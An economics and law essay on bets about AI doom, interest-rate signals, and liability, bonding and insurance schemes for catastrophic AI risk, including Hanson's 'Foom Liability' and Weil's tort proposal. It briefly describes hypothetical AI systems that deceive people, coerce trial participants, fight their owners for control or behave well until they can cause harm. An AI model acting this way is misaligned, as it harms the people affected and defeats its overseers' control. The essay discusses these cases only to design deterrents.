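The best-known bets of this kind are about whether AI will kill everyone. In January 2017 Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that AI will soon destroy humanity. Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, unless "nonaligned" AI, meaning roughly AI outside human control, has ended the world by 1 January 2030.

*My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the full terms of Caplan's bet, which are surprisingly thorough for $100. The world counts as not having ended if biological humans are still running around on the Earth's surface. Neither man may claim that they are living in a simulation. If Caplan dies, Yudkowsky owes the money to his heirs. Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately uses AI to end the world, though he almost certainly couldn't collect. He said he would have accepted the same odds on the world ending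 from any cause, since he won't be paid in any of those cases.

The next bet, a hundred times larger, was between Greg Colbourn, an investor, and Vasco Grilo, a donor to animal charities. In 2024, Colbourn thought that artificial general intelligence was at most five years away and would then have about a 90% chance of bringing doom. Grilo put the yearly risk of human extinction over the next decade at one in ten million. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes the deal. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they must transfer €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses.

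Colbourn has since made at least two similar arrangements. *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025) describes one, in which bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI US. Colbourn promised $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation, provided that more than a billion biological humans are alive on each date. More than a billion were alive in July 2026, so the first payment fell due.

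The other bet is with Caplan, who wrote in 2026 that only Yudkowsky had tried to make such a bet with him before. Caplan paid Colbourn $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). He noted that this time he will double his money in under four years. He thought someone worried about AI should also like the bet better than in 2017, because AI has advanced faster than most people expected.

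### What the odds imply

Suppose Ann pays Bob $1 now and he repays *R* dollars after *T* years if they survive. Bob puts the probability of doom by then at *q*. Money earns a return of *r* a year after inflation, and if Bob were certain to survive he would be equally happy with $1 now or *(1 + r)^T* dollars later. If he cannot borrow elsewhere and has no savings to spend, he gains from the bet when the repayment he expects to make is worth less than that:

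*(1 − q)R < (1 + r)^T*

If Bob must repay double after four years and the return is 5% a year, the right-hand side is about 1.22, so he gains only if he puts the probability of doom above about 39%.

Ann's condition is the reverse. She gains when *sR > (1 + r)^T*, where *s* is the probability she assigns to being repaid, which requires both that the world survives and that Bob is honest. Grilo made this calculation before betting. He assumed that his money would otherwise earn 5% a year in shares, which multiplies it by 1.20 over 3.67 years, so he needed to expect at least 60% of the promised transfer. He expected 90% and estimated that the bet would raise his donations by about €8,000. But that figure is the difference between €18,000 in 2028 and €10,000 in 2024. In shares, the €10,000 would have grown to about €12,000, so the expected gain is nearer €6,000.

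The two conditions can both hold only if *s* is greater than 1 − *q*, so Ann must be more confident of being repaid than Bob is of surviving. If Ann puts her chance of repayment at 90% and Bob puts the chance of survival at 50%, then on Grilo's figures both would accept any repayment between 1.33 and 2.39 times the original sum.

The four bets run for different lengths of time, so yearly figures are easier to compare. The last column gives the yearly chance of doom at which the pessimist breaks even, if money otherwise earns 5%.

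| Bet | Paid first | Owed if humanity survives | Yearly cost to the pessimist, after inflation | Break-even chance of doom per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 in 2030 | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 in January 2028 | 21% | 13% |
| bruce and Colbourn, 2025 | $5,000 | $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028 | 21% | 13% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 in January 2030 | 19% or more | 12% or more |

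The 2017 bet is therefore very weak evidence of how worried Yudkowsky is. For the bet to be worthwhile, he needed to think doom only about 6% likely over the thirteen years. Caplan regarded it mainly as a bet that real (after-inflation) interest rates would stay below 5.5%, because at that rate he could double his money by 2030 without betting. Colbourn's terms look far more demanding. They would be good evidence that he expects doom if he had no cheaper way to raise the money and no other reason to bet.

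### Why not borrow the money?

Suppose a bank will lend Bob the same $1,000 for four years without security, at 10% a year after inflation. If the world survives, he will owe the bank $1,464, whereas he would owe Ann $2,000. If it doesn't, no one can collect either debt. The bank's loan is therefore better for him whether he thinks doom is 1% or 99% likely.

Zach Stein-Perlman made this objection in the comments on Grilo's post. He thought Colbourn could borrow €10,000, give it to PauseAI and repay about €15,000 four years later. He added that the market for doomsday bets is in effect the market for four-year personal loans.

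Colbourn replied that banks would not lend to him because he has no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise above 15% and he might lose the collateral. Grilo answered more generally that a pessimist should borrow while loans are cheaper than bets, and start betting as well once the next loan would be as expensive as a bet. That makes sense for someone who has used up his cheap credit, but most people who fear AI have not.

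Caplan accuses AI pessimists of not taking their own view seriously. He thinks that if they did, they would obviously borrow massively to enjoy the final years, and he has never met one who claimed to be doing so.

How much they should borrow depends on how likely they think doom is. Suppose Bob has $100,000 to spend in the four years before the deadline and another $100,000 to spend in the four years after it, and can borrow at 10% a year. On Bernoulli's logarithmic curve, he should borrow nothing if he puts the chance of doom below about 32%, about $12,000 if he puts it at 50%, and about $53,000 if he puts it at 90%. Caplan's complaint is therefore fair against someone who is nearly certain of doom, but weak against someone who, by their own estimate, has a 50% chance of having to live on what is left after repaying the loan.

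*You can't really bet on doom*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that a pessimist can be right about the danger and wrong about the date. If she bets on collapse by 2030 and it comes in 2032, she loses the bet. It adds that eccentric spending makes the officials and funders she wants to persuade trust her less, and that people who know they are dying generally don't change their non-medical spending much. We should therefore not expect much more change from someone whose evidence is an argument about AI.

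### Money that must wait until after the end

A cautious optimist will want security for the debt. If Bob puts $20,000 in escrow, Ann can be sure of her money, but the bet no longer helps him.

Suppose Bob has $20,000 invested and wants to spend $10,000 before the world ends. He can spend half of his savings, and if the world survives, the other half will have grown at 5% to about $12,155 after four years. Or he can take $10,000 from Ann and lock up all of his own money to guarantee the repayment of $20,000. His savings grow to $24,310, but he has only $4,310 left after paying Ann. He spends the same amount beforehand either way, so the bet leaves him no better off if the world ends. Yudkowsky himself raised this objection to Colbourn's plans, and others repeated it under Grilo's post.

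Colbourn answered that he intended to keep about half of his wealth for the long term anyway, because he thought there was about an even chance of surviving the next five years. But Bob, in the example, also keeps money for a future in which he survives, and the bet is worthwhile for him only if his investments more than double. If they triple, spending his own $10,000 leaves him with $30,000, while betting leaves him with $40,000. Colbourn did expect his start-up and cryptocurrency holdings to more than double if humanity survived. By that reasoning, though, he was using Grilo's money to keep a larger stake in his investments, which one commenter said was really a bet on high returns to capital rather than on doom.

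The practical obstacles to securing such a bet are just as serious. Colbourn offered bets of up to $250,000 and considered pledging a house he rents out, but someone who had consulted a lawyer told him such a contract would probably be unenforceable. Escrow requires a trustworthy agent, and an automatic contract that holds cryptocurrency needs far more collateral than the debt, in case prices collapse. Colbourn preferred to rely on his public reputation, which he said he valued more than the sums at stake, though he accepted that strangers had no reason to believe him.

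Without security, the optimist has to worry that a sincere pessimist may not save the money to pay. The more firmly Bob believes the world will end, the less reason he has to keep $2,000 for afterwards. One commenter thought that even an altruistic pessimist might break the promise, since spending the last of the money on prevention could seem more important than repaying a debt that would probably never matter. Colbourn disagreed. He put the chance of doom at about 60% and said he would pay even if it were 90%, because people who sacrifice the common good for quick gains had created the danger. Grilo expected the world of 2027 to look much like the present, so he did not expect Colbourn to become desperate enough to default.

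Grilo's argument is reassuring only if he is right about the risk from AI. If AI looks far more dangerous in 2027 than it did in 2024 but everyone is still alive, Colbourn will owe the money just when he most wants to spend it on something else. Moving the payment date to a year after the deadline would help a little, because a pessimist who had spent everything would have time to earn the money back.

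A court may refuse to enforce a wager, so bruce used a conditional gift deed, which is a written promise to make a gift if a stated number of people are alive on a stated date, and published a template for others to adapt. bruce chose this form because it was easy to obtain and did not claim that it was the most enforceable. Even if the deed is valid, the debtor may not have the money to pay. The comparison with a loan also stays the same, because the pessimist owes the same sum in the same circumstances.

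### Bets made to be seen

Colbourn said he bet mainly to show how seriously he took the danger, and he thought a smaller sum would attract less notice. He had hoped to bet against an enemy, someone who wants AI developed as fast as possible, instead of a fellow donor who broadly shared his values.

A commenter objected that bets become less useful when people present a financial loss as a statement of belief and hope to make up for it through publicity. Colbourn denied that he was making a loss. He thought there was a 50% chance he would never have to repay, and otherwise expected his investments to cover the debt.

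Even so, the publicity makes his belief hard to measure. On Grilo's figures, a person who values only the €10,000 should accept only if they put the probability of doom above 40%. If the attention is worth another €5,000 to their cause, the threshold falls to about 10%. Colbourn also said that a euro given to PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than two given in 2028. Anyone who believes that should accept however unlikely they think doom is, since the bet provides one euro in 2024 for every two owed in 2028. His belief about the value of early money depends on his fear of early doom, but someone who merely thought that political campaigns work best when they start early could accept the same terms.

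Refusing a prepaid bet proves even less, because the person may have savings, be able to borrow more cheaply, or be unable to promise that they will have €20,000 in four years.

### Betting on laws and smaller harms

Instead of betting on the end of the world, a pessimist can bet on events that she would survive. One suggestion is to bet that governments will pass protective laws. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the United States bans new AI data centres before 2030, and Ann and Bob both put the chance of a ban at 20%. Ann expects to survive either way, so she will sell the ticket for anything above 20 cents. Bob thinks he has a 90% chance of living to use his money if the ban passes, and only 50% if it doesn't. For him, buying at a price *c* is worthwhile when

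0.2 × 0.9 × (1 − *c*) > 0.8 × 0.5 × *c*,

which means paying up to about 31 cents. At 25 cents they both gain, although they agree completely about the politics. Bob wins in the future where he can enjoy the money and loses mostly in the one where he can't.

The scheme avoids the problem of collecting, but it measures how much Bob thinks a ban would help, in proportion, rather than how likely he thinks the world is to end. If he thought he had a 9% chance of surviving with a ban and a 5% chance without one, he would still pay up to 31 cents, because only the ratio of the two chances matters. Anyone who read the market as a political forecast would also be misled, since neither party thinks the chance of a ban is as high as 25%.

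Bob may also be wrong to prefer money in the world with the ban. If he wants to spend it on preventing doom, it may be most useful when a good law has narrowly failed, and nearly useless when a very good one has passed. He also can't spend his stake on campaigning while the bet runs, and his offer to pay if the law fails gives other people a small incentive to block it. Someone who thinks AI is harmless may have no opinion about whether Congress will pass a ban, so this kind of bet may not bring the two sides of the original dispute together.

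Bets on smaller harms are simpler. Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky, on whether world output will quadruple or halve, leaves people to collect in most of the futures it covers. In another wager, the side expecting no upheaval wins only if every condition on a list holds in the United States on 14 February 2029. Under the terms quoted in *zeshen's Shortform*, for example, unemployment must be no higher than 18%, and output must be between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level. zeshen would take that side on every condition except one, which requires that no official job category has lost half its jobs. zeshen thought some categories were so small that one might well lose half its jobs by chance.

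*You can't really bet on doom* recommends such intermediate bets because a person who keeps winning them becomes more believable about the larger danger. How much her credibility grows depends on the kind of disaster she expects. If she thinks AI will first put millions out of work and then escape control, a rise in unemployment supports the first half of her prediction. But someone who expects a system to behave well until it can kill everyone has no reason to predict a rise in unemployment, so years of stable employment would not count against her view.

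### Reading the danger from interest rates

A prepaid bet on the end of the world is a loan that won't be repaid if the world ends. The same is true of every other long loan, so the bond market may already reflect what investors think about that risk. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a forum post and developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

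They rely on the Ramsey rule, a standard relationship in economics:

*r = ρ + σg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth rate. *ρ* measures how much people discount the future, partly because they may not live to see it, and *σ* measures how much they want to keep their spending steady over time. If people expect to be dead or enormously rich, they have little reason to save, so lenders become scarce and interest rates rise. With *σ* at 1 and *ρ* at 1%, an increase in growth from 2% to 30% a year would raise the real rate from 3% to 31%. Extinction risk raises *ρ*. Lenders who would otherwise want 5% would demand about 21% if they all saw a 13% yearly chance of doom, which is the break-even figure in two of Colbourn's bets.

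Actual rates are nowhere near that. The real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022. In the Mercatus Center podcast episode *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded that March, Halperin put it at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within the historical range. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors are right to expect no such transformation soon, or they are badly wrong and worried people can borrow cheaply to pay for safety work. They also suggested betting that real rates will rise. But that bet pays a pessimist only if other investors come to share her fear while she still has time to spend the profit.

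The evidence that fear of death reduces saving comes mostly from individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A young person deciding whether to study has far more plans to change than an old person with a settled household, which may explain why these findings seem to conflict with the small effect of a fatal diagnosis on spending. We can't learn from either case what happens when everybody faces the same danger at once. Chow and his co-authors searched for studies of how existential risk affects interest rates and found almost none.

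Economists also dispute whether faster growth would raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that "economic growth" is not one thing, so its effect on rates need not be simple. In a model by Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. This can happen because households in the model differ. If the gains go to people who own risky assets, the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may expect to become poorer, and so save more.

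Recent movements in bond yields fit poorly with the original argument. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner.

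In a simple model with identical investors, this would mean that the average release lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Alternatively, investors may have expected slower growth in consumption. It would be strange if faster progress in AI convinced investors that it was less likely to transform or destroy the world, so Andrews and Farboodi also consider other explanations for the fall in yields. Maresca's is one. Another is that rich people save most of what they gain from AI and buy safe bonds with it. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Howard Kung, James Paron and a co-author, supports a third explanation, that growth from AI would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. The data don't show which explanation is right. To treat a rise in yields as a sign of fear,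 a pessimist would have to rule out an expected boom. An optimist would have to rule out all three of the other explanations before taking comfort from low yields.

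## What if the person taking the risk could not pay for the damage?

Anyone who prepays a doomsday bet runs the risk that the pessimist won't have the money when it falls due. Jeff Kaufman avoided a similar risk by collecting the money first. In *Bets, Bonds, and Kindergarteners* (jefftk, 2021), he describes how his four-year-old daughter, Anna, wanted to play with some messy packing material. He didn't expect her to clean it up, so he asked her for a dollar before she started. Anna played, tidied up and got her dollar back. If she hadn't tidied up, he would have done it himself and kept the dollar.

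Anna's dollar was a bond, money deposited before a risky activity and forfeited if specified damage follows. It also gave her a reason to tidy up. Kaufman used a bet to settle a different dispute, with his six-year-old, Lily, who didn't want to visit a park where she had once met a lot of bees. He staked $1 against her 10 cents that they would meet none. Those odds implied about a 9% chance of bees. There were no bees, so Lily paid. One side always pays in a bet, whereas the depositor loses a bond only if the damage occurs.

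A bond lets someone who thinks a risk is small take it at her own expense. Suppose the landlord makes Ann put $1,000,000 in escrow for a year to cover Bob's loss if her process causes an accident. She thinks the chance of an accident is 0.1%, so she expects to forfeit only $1,000. But if escrow pays three percentage points less than she could earn elsewhere, tying up the money costs her another $30,000. So if the landlord will waive the bond once the safeguard is in place, she will buy the safeguard for $10,000, without Bob having to pay her or convince her that the risk is higher.

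But Ann may not have the million. If she owns $1,250,000 and most of it is in the building, she can't post the bond. She also couldn't have kept the promise that Bob paid her $10,000 for, which was to cover his loss. After an accident she would have $260,000 left, so by Bob's 3% estimate of the risk, the promise was worth $7,800.

### Why a poor firm takes too little care

Lawyers call people judgment-proof if they can't pay in full what a court orders them to pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that this weakens their incentive to take precautions. Someone who owns $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because he can't lose more than he has.

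Suppose a firm worth $10 million has a plant with a 1% chance each year of doing $1 billion of damage to its neighbours. The expected damage is $10 million a year. But the firm can lose no more than it is worth, so the risk costs it only $100,000 a year on average. It will refuse to spend $500,000 a year on a device that would remove the danger entirely, though the device would prevent 20 times that much in expected damage.

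Even if the firm's managers have the probability right, they behave as the managers of a very rich firm would if they thought an accident only 0.01% likely. Neighbours could mistake them for optimists and waste a lot of effort trying to change their minds. If the managers are also optimists, and put the chance at 0.1%, they will spend at most $10,000 on precautions.

Shavell's model shows how care depends on wealth. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the resulting probability of an accident, *L* the damage and *y* the firm's assets. The best level of spending for everyone together minimises *x + p(x)L*. A firm that must pay for any damage it causes, and cares only about expected money, minimises *x + p(x)y*. (Like Shavell, this ignores the fact that money spent on care is no longer there to lose.) Suppose the plant's risk falls with spending like this:

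*p(x) = 1% × 100,000/(100,000 + x)*

The best amount to spend is then $900,000 a year, which cuts the risk to 0.1%. A firm worth $40 million would spend $100,000, which leaves the risk at 0.5%. The firm worth $10 million would spend nothing.

The firm would also run plants that it ought to close. If the plant earns $500,000 a year, the firm gains by keeping it open, even though the neighbours lose an average of $10 million a year. The firm also won't pay to make an accident smaller, because halving the damage to $500 million would save the neighbours an average of $5 million a year and save the firm nothing. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same point about a developer whose AI system might kill a million people. Once the damages would bankrupt the company, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

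The liability rule can affect whether the firm takes precautions. Suppose a $75,000 device would halve the plant's risk. Under strict liability, the device saves the firm only $50,000, so the firm doesn't buy it. Under negligence, if a court would accept the device as sufficient care, the firm avoids all liability and saves $100,000, so it buys the device. But the court has to know what sufficient care is, which is hard with an unfamiliar technology.

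### Deposits, minimum wealth and compulsory insurance

A mining company can dig up the ore, pay out the profits and go bankrupt before it repairs the land. Regulators therefore often demand a reclamation bond, which they return when the company has finished the repairs. But if the repairs cost $10 million and the bond is only $6 million, a company that cares only about money will forfeit the bond rather than make the repairs, and the public will be $4 million short.

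For damage that is hard to estimate, the ecological economists Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed an "assurance bond" in 1990. The person taking the risk would deposit enough money to cover the largest damage that currently seems possible, and would get money back by showing that the danger is smaller. An optimist would have a reason to produce evidence quickly. Bob wouldn't have to prove his 3%, but he and Ann could still argue about the worst case.

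Large deposits also exclude people who should be allowed to take the risk. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but whose expected damage is only about $100,000. A rule requiring owners to have $2 million would exclude some who would gladly pay the $100,000.

Insurance avoids this, because each firm pays a premium roughly equal to its expected damage and the insurer pays for the few accidents that happen. But judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy it. If the man with $30,000 insured himself for $100,000, seven tenths of his premium would cover losses he would never have to bear. For the firm with the dangerous plant, the share is 99%. Governments that want such firms to have insurance must therefore require it.

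Requiring the firm to buy insurance works well if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. Full cover for the plant would cost about $10 million a year if the firm took no precautions, and about $1 million if it spent $900,000 on them. The firm would therefore spend the $900,000, or close the plant if it couldn't earn the $1.9 million needed to pay for the precautions and the insurance.

Requiring a firm to buy liability insurance can make it less careful if the insurer can't see what precautions it takes. Shavell's example is an electric utility worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. Without insurance, the utility would have $200 million at risk, so it might pay for more frequent inspections and better training. With full cover, it may not take these precautions unless the insurer notices and charges more. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory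 liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) also distinguishes between cases where the insurer can observe the firm's care and cases where it can't.

Shavell's earlier paper lists other remedies. Courts can make a parent company or an employer pay, regulators can order precautions directly, and the threat of prison can deter people who have no money to lose. Legislators can also forbid liability insurance, as the Soviet Union did, apparently because it feared that insured people would be careless.

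### An insurer between Ann and Bob

An insurer adds a third estimate of the risk. Suppose the landlord makes Ann insure against Bob's possible $1,000,000 loss, and the insurer puts the chance of an accident at 1.5%. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, it charges her $15,000, or nothing if she installs the safeguard. She installs it because it costs $10,000 and saves her the $15,000 premium plus an expected $1,000 in damage to her own property. If the insurer's estimate were below 0.9%, she would buy the insurance instead of the safeguard, and Bob would have compensation but no extra protection.

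The decision now depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk, hardly at all on Ann's, and not at all on Bob's. The insurer loses money if its estimate is too low and loses customers if it is too high. But Ann will look for the cheapest policy, so she may end up with the most optimistic insurer. The insurer can also be unable to pay for the damage. If it has $100 million in reserve and sells $1 billion of cover, it stands to lose only a tenth of what it has promised, so somebody has to check its reserves as well.

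Nuclear power is a long-running example of compulsory cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made American plant owners insure against harm to the public and limited how much they could owe, which encouraged private investment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the limits as of July 2025:

| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Private insurance | $500 million for each site |
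| Payments by all plant owners after an accident | Up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or $15 billion |
| Surcharge on the same owners if that is not enough | Up to about $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million |
| Further relief | Whatever Congress decides |

A site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of private insurance. If insurers had no expenses and every claim used the full $500 million, they would break even if one such accident happened about every 450 years of reactor operation. The premium also has to cover overheads and smaller claims, so insurers presumably expect serious accidents to be rarer than that. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, about half of the $140 million then available.

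The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the payments after an accident as industry self-insurance. They give owners a reason to worry about safety at competitors' plants, where an accident could cost them $158 million for each reactor they own. But owners are not legally liable for damage above about $16 billion.

It is hard to tell whether nuclear insurers have prevented accidents, because federal regulators were imposing detailed safety rules while the insurers were operating, and there are no uninsured American plants for comparison. Plant owners must also carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up their own sites, which only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company owned by its policyholders, provides. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) calls this company critical to the industry's effective self-regulation. The safety record is consistent with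 the insurers having helped, but it would look much the same if the regulators alone had made plants safer.

### Charging for near misses

Nobody could collect on a bond or an insurance policy after human extinction. Robin Hanson's *Foom Liability* proposes making AI developers pay for smaller accidents that resemble one that could cause extinction. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very fast, its values change, and it escapes its owners' control before they act. Hanson reasons that for every such disaster there would be many near misses, such as a system that tries to hide its plans and fails. A developer who has to pay heavily for near misses also has reason to prevent the disaster.

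Hanson would apply strict liability, as the law does to people who use dynamite or keep tigers, and set the damages by a formula:

*D = (M + H) × F^N*

*H* is the victims' loss. Legislators would choose *M*, which must be above zero, and *F*, which must be above one. *N* is the number of these conditions that contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it had a wide scope of tasks
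- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property from others.

If the victims lose $10 million, *M* is $1 million and *F* is 3, the developer owes $11 million when none of the eight conditions applies, $891 million when four apply, and about $72 billion when all eight apply. Few firms could pay that, so Hanson would require developers to buy liability insurance.

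Hanson offers this as a compromise for people who disagree about the danger, because developers would rarely pay the larger sums if foom were unlikely. Yudkowsky, who is much more worried than Hanson, said he could see it helping if it were enforced worldwide. People on both sides would still have to agree on the value of *F*, and a pessimist will want a higher value.

The law professor Gabriel Weil would have juries estimate the danger. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system that can't honestly recruit enough people for a drug trial, so it deceives or coerces them. The drug harms 100 participants, who lose $100,000 each, or $10 million in all. The jury also decides that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Because no court could collect damages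 after the catastrophe, Weil would charge the developer the $2 billion now as punitive damages, meaning damages beyond what the victims lost. Each participant would receive an extra $20 million.

Such an award is 200 times what each participant lost, which brings back the problem of people profiting from an accident. In a later note on his scheme, Hanson suggested paying much of the money to a wider group than the victims.

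The $2 billion also covers the risk only if every deployment like this one leads to a lawsuit. In an interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil says he would spread the expected cost of catastrophes over the cases that reach court. If one deployment in ten led to a lawsuit, the award would have to be $20 billion. He believes existing insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, so even the damages for a near miss might be too large to insure.

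Weil considered Hanson's formula arbitrary because it gives every condition equal weight and because many of the conditions aren't yes-or-no questions. Filan suggested looking for a simple formula that comes close to Weil's calculation and leaves juries less discretion. Weil thought legislators could adopt such a formula if it were good enough, but that nobody yet knew how to write one.

### Objections and replies

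Juries may be bad at estimating a 0.2% chance of catastrophe. Weil answers that every safety policy relies on such an estimate, and that a jury has at least seen how the system failed, while a regulator has to judge beforehand. He adds that juries needn't be accurate as long as they don't consistently estimate too high or too low. That is true if their errors are random, but each side will bring its own expert. If those experts disagree as Ann and Bob do, the lawsuit would reopen the original argument with much more money at stake, and the award for risking $1 trillion could be anything from $1 billion to $30 billion.

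American law is also an obstacle. Weil wrote in 2024 that courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and are reluctant to award a high multiple of the victims' loss. He thinks state courts or legislators could change both rules. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends similar reforms, including strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some uses of AI and wider use of punitive damages.

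Filan objected that a penalty for risking a catastrophe will not deter a developer who thinks one is impossible. Weil concedes that liability alone would not deter such a developer, and would therefore also require insurance, because an insurer's profits depend on caution. A regulator would decide how much harm a system might do, and the developer could release it only after finding an affordable policy for that amount or investors willing to put up the capital.

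In a LessWrong post also called *Foom Liability*, the author at first thought Hanson's proposal amounted to something close to a ban on advanced AI, but on reflection preferred the proposal to a ban or a pause. The author suggested requiring the most ambitious laboratories to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage.

Weil accepts that his scheme would fail if catastrophes gave no warning. A system that behaves perfectly until it can do enormous harm will never cause a near miss, so its developer will never expect to pay for one. Developers might also find it cheaper to prevent small, embarrassing failures than large ones. Weil would therefore increase punitive damages only to the extent that preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. If juries can make that distinction, this limit would keep developers from fixing only the small failures, but it would not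 help with catastrophes that give no warning.

He rejects Price-Anderson as a model for AI because it moves the largest losses from the industry to the public. He thinks this may be tolerable for nuclear plants, which regulators know how to make safe, but that nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. A limit on liability would leave developers with no financial reason to worry about the worst outcomes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* draws a different lesson from nuclear power and proposes a mutual insurer. The leading AI companies would insure one another through it, which would give them reason to demand precautions.

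### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could provide some of the missing money. An insurer that sells a catastrophe bond takes the investors' money in advance, pays them a high rate of interest, and keeps the money if a stated disaster happens. The insurer holds the full amount from the start, so it doesn't have to trust anyone to pay later. If investors put up $100 million for a year and earn $5 million beyond the safe rate unless the disaster happens, they break even if the probability of the disaster is about 4.8%.

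*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports a suggestion that the prices of catastrophe bonds could reveal what investors collectively know about extreme AI risks. But if investors are risk-averse, the price would probably overstate their estimate of the danger. The paper also argues that the bonds can't replace the work of setting standards and auditing companies. Investors who lend money for a year have little opportunity to inspect a laboratory.

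These bonds do not yet exist for AI because nobody has found an accepted trigger for payment, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026). Hurricane bonds can use measurements of the storm. An AI provider might have an outage or withdraw a model without causing its customers much insured loss, and a serious loss might occur without either event. A bond triggered by those events could therefore pay nothing while the insurer suffered large losses.

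The paper also considers a government guarantee like the one for terrorism insurance in the United States. This option would have the most capacity to cover extreme losses, but the paper rates it the least likely to win political support in the near term, because no AI accident has yet forced governments to act. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) had already proposed the government as insurer of last resort.

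### What insurers would cover in late 2026

By late 2026, AI companies wanted far more insurance than anyone would sell them. In *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, insurers put the largest companies' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, said these companies were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million.

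Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, similarly warned investors when it filed to go public that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. In the filing, Anthropic also disclosed a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that insurance had not fully covered, according to Sellers (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

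Insurers have been removing coverage for AI from ordinary business policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition, which includes any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create text, images, audio, video or code. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* expects them to spread to other policies, including those that protect company directors.

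An insurer that files an exclusion may not use it, and most policies still don't mention AI. The broker Aon estimates that over 90% of insured AI risks fall under policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude them. Such policies may pay for a faulty factory robot, but they offer little protection against a disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophic risks from advanced AI, because these policies exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure and set low limits on each claim. Specialised AI policies have gaps too. Bloomberg Law describes some that cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude systems whose workings the customer can't explain.

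Like someone who declines a bet, an insurer may refuse cover without being a pessimist. It may have no figure it trusts, or may fear that thousands of customers using the same model will all claim at once. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the government to help build a market that would speed up the use of AI. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that the exclusions were a backward step and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere.

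AI companies may need the insurance more than earlier technology firms did. Section 230, a 1996 US law, largely protects websites from liability for what their users post. Moody's Analytics, quoted in the Wall Street Journal report, thinks the law may protect AI companies less because they contribute materially to the content. If courts agree, developers will have more reason to take precautions against harms they could afford to pay for.

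Compulsory insurance for larger harms would currently be much harsher than its supporters intend. The lower figure proposed on LessWrong, $10 billion, is 200 times Munich Re's limit. A developer required to have this much cover could release its system only by setting aside the money itself, so the rule would favour the richest companies and stop the others, however safe their systems were.

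## Why do bets and payments fail against unknown unknowns, and what can replace them?

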